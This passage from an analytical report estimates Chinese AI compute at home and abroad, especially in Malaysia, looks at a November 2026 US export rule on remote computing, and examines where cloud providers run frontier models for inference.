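According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has 7% as much computing capacity as Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The figure is 5.5% when compared with the higher estimate for Colossus 2 from late November.

The fifth building can reportedly hold 100,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will install its Ascend 950DT there and fill about three-quarters of the space. On those assumptions, the building would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, which is less computing capacity per megawatt than the existing buildings have. An unconfirmed second phase could bring the campus to 50 buildings, though in August the fifth was the only new building under construction.

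### Zhangbei and the Z.ai data center

Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei may need nearly as much power as Horinger, but it has only about 32,000 H100e by Epoch AI's latest estimate. Each of its roughly 213,000 Nvidia H20 chips draws up to 400 watts, so the site would need about 150 MW, including servers and network equipment. The H20 is slower than the H100 but has more memory, so the H100e figure probably understates Zhangbei's capacity to run trained models.

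In July 2026, Bloomberg reported on a data center of roughly 1 GW for Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu AI. If it were already running at that size, it would be one of the three most powerful AI sites in the world. None of the five largest sites that Epoch AI knows of is in China, so 1 GW is probably the data center's designed power rather than its current power.

Designed power is an especially poor guide to computing capacity in China because capacity depends so much on the choice of chip. A gigawatt would provide about 480,000 H100e at Horinger's ratio, but only about 215,000 with H20s.

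### The plan to move computing west

In 2022, China's government started "Eastern Data, Western Computing," a program that designates areas for large data centers and improves their network connections to eastern cities. Most users and companies are in the crowded east, while the inland provinces have more land, cheaper power and, in the north, cool air. Horinger and Zhangbei are in separate designated areas.

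The plan suits work that can tolerate a short delay, such as training and data storage. Horinger is about 400 km from Beijing, so a signal takes roughly 2 milliseconds each way. That delay is too long for chips sharing a single layer of a model, but a chatbot user would hardly notice it. The plan also designates some areas in the east, so not all computing moves inland.

*More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the program's 2025 target as 300 EFLOPS, or 3 × 10²⁰ calculations per second, on 32-bit numbers. An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ of these per second, so the target equals about 4.5 million H100s. That is more than twice the roughly 2 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for China at the end of 2025.

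The two numbers measure different things. H100e is based on 8-bit calculations by AI chips, while the official target covers the country's total computing capacity and does not show how much was built. Hanso reports that China had 633 large data centers and 14 national supercomputing centers in 2023. Many of their machines presumably do no AI work.

### Why Chinese sites are undercounted

Estimates of China's share of world AI capacity range from 5% to 15%, which would be 1 to 3 million of the 20.2 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Horinger and Zhangbei together have about 113,000 H100e, or 4 to 11% of China's estimated total. Analysts have therefore not publicly located most of the AI chips in China.

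Secrecy is one reason, and it hides even the systems that Epoch AI listed anonymously in its older dataset. Companies also announce chip counts that are hard to check. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. That cluster would equal about 25,000 H100e if its chips were as fast as the Ascend 950DT.

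Owners of smuggled chips have the strongest reason to hide them. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center (*Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). A satellite image might show such a building's cooling equipment, but analysts who assumed it held Chinese chips or H20s would greatly underestimate its computing capacity.

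### Why Chinese developers rent abroad

Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia's, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets almost three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which implies about 200 times as much total computing output. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine-fold, leaving a total gap of about 100-fold.

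CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. CFR therefore opposes exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China, arguing that three million of them would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Software is another obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the programming tools for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they can use Chinese ones at a higher cost. Renting Nvidia chips in another country avoids both problems, and this was possible under US rules until November 2026.

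### DayOne's campus in Malaysia

The largest known AI site outside the United States is in Nusajaya Tech Park in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI has ranked the campus fifth in the world by power. DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the international arm of the Chinese data center operator GDS, bought the land in 2021, according to its *About Us* page.

| Date | IT power (MW) | H100e | Evidence |
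|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 50 | 34,000 | DayOne's website |
| January 2026 | 240 | 282,000 | Six buildings looked complete |
| October 2026 | 473 | 584,000 | Projected from images taken in the spring |

Only the first two rows describe buildings that were finished at the time. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* counts the last four buildings as running because it assumes they took three months after April to complete and another three to reach full capacity. Nobody appears to have confirmed that they opened on schedule, so 240 MW is the safer figure.

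Even that figure is somewhat uncertain. DayOne reported 390 MW "in service" across Johor in January 2026, but a company that leases out buildings may use the phrase for halls that are ready for a tenant's chips. Epoch AI infers that the site uses Nvidia's H100 and B300 chips, but it lists the chip owner as unknown and names no tenant.

People still often describe the campus as Chinese capacity, which may be partly right. On December 3, 2026, Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* reported that DayOne had ended its relationship with Speedmatrix after the US government put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud with links to Alibaba. DayOne and Speedmatrix must have done some business, but it is unclear how much or whether it involved Nusajaya.

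DayOne plans an expansion in Johor worth about $7 billion (Ganesan, 2026, *DayOne Invests Approx. RM28 Billion To Expand Malaysian Data Centre In Johor*). At Abilene's cost per megawatt, that would pay for about 180 MW, including chips. It could pay for several times as much if tenants or other companies bought the chips.

### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, is the best-documented case of a Chinese developer using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, which Alice Huang founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in the region. By the end of 2024, Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five foreign markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026).

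Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records covering about $13.3 billion of computing deals in 2024 and 2025. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), The Straits Times' summary of the findings, reports that Alibaba's Singapore unit appears often in the records. The unit paid billions in refundable deposits and made agreements for Blackwell systems and for computing capacity through 2028.

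The $13.3 billion combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it may count some money more than once. About $300 million of it is for agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The total therefore doesn't measure Alibaba's foreign capacity, but even a tenth of it would buy about 43,000 H100e at Abilene's prices, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Zhangbei.

At least some of the chips were reportedly in Johor. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL responded that it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls (SoyaCincau, *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*, 2026). YTL's statement could be true even if Alibaba used the chips, because renting them remotely was not in itself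 an export under the rules at the time.

Alibaba also opened two data centers of its own in Johor in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). The article attributes part of the demand to customers who cannot find enough capacity in Singapore. The two data centers are for general cloud computing, and the number of AI chips in them is not public.

### Other sites abroad

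Chinese companies also use or are building data centers elsewhere in Johor and in Norway. The table lists the evidence for each Chinese user and includes two sites in Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore.

| Site | Owner or operator | Reported Chinese user | Power | Evidence for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | DayOne (chip owner unknown) | None named | 240–473 MW | DayOne's former ties to Speedmatrix |
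| YTL site in Johor, Malaysia | YTL, with Speedmatrix operating the chips | Alibaba | Not public | New York Times report |
| Alibaba Cloud in Johor, Malaysia | Alibaba | Alibaba and its customers | Not public | Alibaba's announcement |
| Sedenak Tech Park, Malaysia | ByteDance and others | ByteDance | Not public | Nikkei Asia report |
| Glomfjord expansion, Norway | Nscale | ByteDance | 6.4 MW running | EconoTimes report |
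| Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia | Oracle | None known | About 84,000 H100e | None |
| Planned site in Batam, Indonesia | Firmus and DayOne | None known | 360 MW planned | None |

ByteDance shares Sedenak Tech Park with Oracle and the Singapore company Keppel. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* uses satellite images from 2020 and 2024 to show how data centers replaced a textile complex there. Epoch AI also tracks a second DayOne campus in Johor, at Kempas.

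American companies are also large customers in the region. Satariano and Wu (2026), in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, describe both American and Chinese technology companies investing billions of dollars in Malaysia, so attributing all Malaysian capacity to Chinese tenants would overstate the Chinese share.

The 360 MW site planned in Batam could serve either Chinese or non-Chinese tenants. BTW Media's *Firmus, Nvidia plan 360MW AI hub in Batam* presents the island as a place for projects too large for Singapore. A landlord such as DayOne can build first and then look for tenants from any country, though US rules now make Chinese tenants much harder to accept.

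### The US rule of November 2026

Before the new rule, Chinese companies could use advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia by renting them from a foreign company without a license, or they could try to buy them through a local subsidiary, which required one. Some companies may have ignored the license requirement after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia had bought Blackwell chips without a license. When BIS restated the requirement in May 2026, it also told legitimate data center operators that they did not need to stop existing operations.

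The November rule closes much of the first route by targeting "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a license when the company exporting, reexporting or transferring the chips knows the data center will supply Chinese customers above the threshold of 12 million TPP.

At Nusajaya's ratio of computing capacity to power, the threshold corresponds to about 0.6 MW. The whole campus would have 770 times the threshold computing capacity.

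Morrison Foerster describes several terms that make the rule hard to avoid:

- Data centers count as one if they are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot get around the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among connected sites.
- A change of use can require a license. If an operator imported chips for a European customer and later rented them to a Chinese one above the threshold, the rule would apply even though the original export was legal.
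- American chips remain covered after a manufacturer builds them into foreign-made servers, however small their part of the server's value.
- Existing data centers that miss the February 2027 deadline for a license "face future export restrictions".

The rule controls the movement and use of chips, so not every cloud service counts as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that BIS's older position on cloud computing still applies, but more narrowly. A Chinese company can still rent a few hundred H100s at each of several unconnected data centers, which could be useful for running finished models but not for a large training run.

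The penalty for existing data centers also concerns their future supply of chips. An operator willing to go without new American chips might continue to serve a Chinese tenant with the ones it already has. DayOne and its competitors could hardly accept that, since they depend on Nvidia's latest chips to attract tenants.

BIS cited the risk of diversion to justify the rule's separate license requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries. American companies are exempt from the requirement, which gives landlords in Johor and Batam a strong reason to prefer them as tenants.

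The market seems to have reacted quickly. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that Asian data centers were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. An index of rental prices for Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 per chip-hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The rule is a plausible cause of the 7% drop, but new chips coming into use could also have lowered prices. If American companies took over the Malaysian capacity, a count by host country would not change.

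### The effect on Moonshot and Z.ai

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to foreign computing capacity.

That forecast describes the worst case. BIS could grant some licenses, and Moonshot could rent small amounts below the threshold or find more chips in China. Chinese companies also have a reason to emphasize the damage if they hope Washington will soften the rule, though they may equally want to play it down to reassure investors.

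Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, but the US rule can explain only part of the delay. One of the sources partly blamed measures by OpenAI and Anthropic to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the rule could push the release into 2027. This suggests that Z.ai's gigawatt data center is not full of suitable chips, since losing foreign capacity would otherwise matter much less.

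The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says DeepSeek's flagship model is also stalling. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* likewise treats the chip rule and the measures against distillation as a joint threat. Their effects will be hard to separate because both tightened at about the same time.

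### Home and foreign shares by developer

Moonshot is the only one of the four developers below whose foreign share of computing capacity can be estimated even roughly. If computing capacity alone determined the time between its releases, a doubling from six months to twelve would mean that Moonshot expected to lose half of its capacity. If only three of the six months depended on computing, that part would have to grow to nine months, which implies a loss of two-thirds of capacity. The foreign share could also be below half, because Moonshot would need extra time to adapt its software to Chinese chips.

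| Developer | Capacity in China | Capacity abroad | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Amount not public | Amount and locations not public | Very roughly half to two-thirds |
| Alibaba | 32,000 H100e at Zhangbei, and unknown sites | Reported Nvidia chips in Johor, amount not public | Unknown, possibly large |
| ByteDance | Amount not public | Sedenak in Malaysia, and reportedly Glomfjord in Norway | Unknown |
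| DeepSeek | Amount not public | No known site | Unknown |

Alibaba's foreign capacity could well exceed its capacity at Zhangbei, but the company has many other data centers in China, so comparing its Malaysian capacity with Zhangbei alone would exaggerate the foreign share.

ByteDance may be able to keep more of its foreign capacity than other Chinese developers, because the November rule exempts commercial recommender systems such as the one behind TikTok. But the exemption would not cover training a language model on the same chips.

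If Chinese tenants had used all 282,000 H100e at the Nusajaya campus in January 2026, it would have provided 9 to 22% of the combined capacity in China and at Nusajaya, depending on which estimate for China is right. Counting that capacity by tenant instead of host country would have added about 1.4 percentage points to China's share of the world total. Some of the tenants may not be Chinese, which would lower these figures, but including other rented sites in Malaysia and elsewhere would raise them.

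## Where finished models are run for users

Cloud companies offer finished models in far more countries than developers are known to train them in. Around the start of November 2026, customers could call Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from Amazon cloud regions in 26 countries, counting Taiwan, but they could require the model to run in a specific region in only three of those countries. Most of the computing behind such services is probably still in the United States. Even on a high estimate, less than a quarter of the capacity that ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at the end of 2025 was outside the United States.

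### Why inference spreads more easily than training

Operators can divide inference into small independent jobs, because each request needs only the group of chips that holds one copy of the model. Unlike the chips in a training run, the copies don't have to exchange results. An operator can put one copy in Virginia and another in Stockholm, and send requests to Virginia if the Stockholm site fails.

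Some customers also need the model to run in a particular place. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes an American organization whose engineers wanted to use Claude for programming. Its compliance team required all prompts, answers and intermediate processing to stay in Amazon's London region, and sending the requests from London was not enough to ensure this.

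*The geography of AI compute*, an article about research for the OECD, gives shorter delays as another reason to have chips nearby, but this is a weak reason for most uses of a chatbot.

### How much delay distance adds

Every 100 km of optical fiber between the user and the data center adds about one millisecond to the round trip. London is about 5,900 km from Northern Virginia, and Sydney is about 12,300 km from Oregon, so the minimum delays are about 59 and 123 milliseconds. The delays in the table are 50% higher to account for indirect cable routes and network equipment. The task lengths are illustrative.

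| Task | Time without the delay | Round trips | Added from London to Virginia | Added from Sydney to Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chat answer | 10 seconds | 1 | 0.09 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| Agent working on the user's computer | 10 minutes | 50 | 4.4 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Spoken reply | 1 second | 1 | 0.09 seconds | 0.18 seconds |

An agent task takes more round trips than a written answer because the model sends commands to the user's computer, such as opening a file or running a program, and needs each result before it can continue. But distance adds only 1 to 2% to the time either one takes. It matters more in a spoken conversation, where an extra fifth of a second is a noticeable pause.

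A distant data center with idle chips can easily respond faster than a nearby one with a queue. Companies therefore have little reason to build large inference sites in every country just to reduce network delay. Customers' legal requirements are probably a stronger reason to build locally.

### The Oxford study of cloud regions

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by University of Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), is the best-known study of which countries have AI chips for rent. It compares countries by the AI computing on their territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of those that supply the chips.

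The study covers nine cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the world market. They are Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. The researchers used the providers' websites and customer interfaces to record which AI chips were available in each cloud region.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI chips. The next table combines the locations of these 132 regions with their operators' home countries, which come from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*.

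| Area | Regions with AI chips located there | Regions run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (for companies, all of Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 57 | 0 |
| **Total** | **132** | **132** |

The regions with AI chips were in 33 countries, though The Decoder gives 32. In 24 of them, customers could rent chips suited to training, while the other nine had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only South American country on the list and South Africa the only African one. Most of the chips were Nvidia's, so nearly every country depended on an American supplier even where a local company ran the data center. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries passed the study's strictest test of ownership, which requires a country to have data centers on its own territory that its own companies operate.

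The method shows whether a region has a type of chip available, but not how many, so a region with 500 chips counts as much as one with 50,000. The European Union had one more region than the United States but has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly three-quarters for the United States.

Two later counts are not direct updates of the study:

- S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) reports that six large providers increased their number of cloud regions by 7% in 2025, but it includes regions without AI chips.
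- viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud 2026 Q3* (2026) lists capacity in 48 countries as of July 2026. It covers 588 companies instead of nine, so most of the increase from 33 countries may come from the wider search. Many of the 588 also resell capacity that is located somewhere else.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data center projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value, which is a better measure of size than a project count. These companies are subject to US law wherever they build.

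### Storing data in a country and running the model there

Companies that sell access to models make two separate promises about location. **Data residency** means they store a customer's prompts, files and answers in a given place. **Inference residency** means they also run the model on chips in that place. Providers offer inference residency in fewer places because it requires local AI chips, while data residency requires only disks.

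| Service in late 2026 | Where customers can choose to keep data | Where they can require the model to run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, directly | United States, Europe, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | United States, Europe, United Arab Emirates |
| Anthropic, directly | United States | United States |
| Claude on Google's cloud | United States, Europe, Asia-Pacific | United States, Europe, Asia-Pacific |
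| Models on Microsoft Azure | The Azure geography the customer selects | A data zone or a single geography, depending on the model |

OpenAI defines "Europe" as the European Economic Area and Switzerland, which excludes Britain. British customers can store their data in Britain, but OpenAI may process it elsewhere. Stargate UK was meant to provide processing in Britain, but the project was paused, and OpenAI's own service still doesn't let customers require it.

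OpenAI has expanded the list of places where customers can require its models to run. When the company first offered data storage in ten places, the United States was the only one on that list, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*.

The Emirati option is more limited than the other two. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists only GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna for it, with no image generation. But the option shows that OpenAI already runs some models on chips in the United Arab Emirates. No chips are known to be running at Stargate UAE, so OpenAI is probably using another data center in the country, of unknown size.

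OpenAI's inference residency guarantee covers only the work done on AI chips, so ordinary processors elsewhere may still extract text from an uploaded PDF, check a login or route a request.

Of the four services, Anthropic's own offers the fewest choices of location. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers can choose "global" inference, which can run anywhere, or "us" inference, which runs in the United States and costs 10% more. OpenAI also adds 10% for its regional service on models released since March 5, 2026. In both cases, customers pay less if they let the company choose where the model runs.

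Anthropic's customers can get more choice of region through cloud companies. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists regional service in Europe and Asia-Pacific through both Amazon and Google, and in Canada through Amazon only. Microsoft offers regional service only in the United States, with Europe listed as "coming soon".

### Routing between regions

Cloud companies can process a request in a different region from the one that receives it. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, customers have up to three options for each model. In-region processing keeps the request in one region. Geographic routing can send it to any of several regions in an area such as the EU, and global routing can send it to any supported commercial region worldwide.

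Microsoft's *Deployment types* describes a similar choice between global, data zone and regional processing. The data zones used to be the United States and the EU, and newer wording that Timewell quotes adds Asia-Pacific. All three types keep stored data in the geography the customer selected, so a French company's files could stay in Europe while a data center elsewhere in the world processes them.

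The next table counts countries from AWS's *Regional availability by models*. It leaves out the separate regions for US government agencies.

| Model | Any routing | Geographic routing available | In-region processing available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 | 12 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI's open model) | 11 | 0 | 11 |

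The first column shows where customers can send requests from. Under geographic routing, a request sent from Frankfurt might run in Stockholm or Paris. Only the last column shows countries where the model certainly runs, which for Claude Opus 5.5 are the United States, Britain and Australia.

The most capable models had the fewest options for local processing. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had geographic routing only for customers in the United States and Canada. Older and smaller models offered in-region processing in more countries, perhaps because they need fewer chips or because Amazon had more time to install them. If that pattern continues, a country that requires local processing will usually get the best models later than other countries.

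A model can also become available in more countries without its developer renting any chips. Amazon offers in-region processing of Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 in eight countries, including the United States, Britain and Brazil.

The list for Claude Opus 5.5 includes the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, where Iranian attacks damaged Amazon data centers in March 2026. Customers there can use only global routing, so they could use the model even if Amazon had no working AI chips in either country.

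### How much of this capacity is abroad

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own totals probably leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run the two developers' models. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that these chips would add roughly 25% to each developer's total. Nobody has published how much of that extra capacity is abroad, but two assumptions give a plausible range.

The low assumption is that 20% is abroad, the same as the estimated foreign share of all AI capacity outside China. This may be too low for inference, because training is more concentrated in the United States.

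The high assumption comes from the Oxford study. American companies ran 87 cloud regions with AI chips, and at least 61 of those (70%) were outside the United States. If every region had the same capacity, 70% of cloud-run inference could be abroad. That is almost certainly too high, because the regions in the United States are probably larger on average.

The calculation also has to include the developers' own capacity. The estimates for the end of 2025, which rely largely on the same 20% assumption, place about 13% of OpenAI's capacity and 11% of Anthropic's abroad.

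| End of 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own capacity (H100e) | 1,700,000 | At least 1,000,000 |
| Extra capacity run by cloud companies, at 25% (H100e) | 425,000 | 250,000 |
| Extra capacity abroad, low assumption (H100e) | 85,000 | 50,000 |
| Extra capacity abroad, high assumption (H100e) | 298,000 | 175,000 |
| Foreign share of the combined total, low | 14% | 13% |
| Foreign share of the combined total, high | 24% | 23% |

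Adding the cloud-run models raises the foreign share by only one or two percentage points under the low assumption and by 11 or 12 under the high one. Even if OpenAI's extra capacity were at the upper limit of 50% and 70% of it were abroad, the foreign share would be 32%, leaving the United States with about two-thirds.

The true figure is probably closer to the low end. Anthropic says global routing sends requests to regions with available capacity, and most capacity is in the United States, so many requests from abroad presumably run there unless the customer pays for or selects another option.

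The capacity abroad could still be large compared with well-known sites. If each developer has 5 to 6 GW in December 2026 and the 25% still applies, cloud companies run another 2.5 to 3 GW for the two. Under the low assumption, 500 to 600 MW of that is abroad, more than twice the first stage of Stargate UAE. Spread evenly over the 25 foreign countries on Amazon's list, that would be only 20 to 24 MW per country, which analysts could easily miss.

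### What a count of countries shows

Adding a country to the list takes very little computing capacity. A standard rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips has about 13 terabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model needs only about 2. One rack in each of the 26 countries would total 1,872 chips. At the Abilene campus's ratio of power to chips, they would need about 3.9 MW, less than 0.5% of Abilene's power.

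A developer's model could run in dozens of countries while more than 99% of its capacity stayed in one. A long list of countries is good evidence that many customers can meet local data rules, but the developer may depend little on most of those countries. If a government closed a single rack, this would mainly affect customers who need local processing, because the operator could send everyone else's requests to another country.
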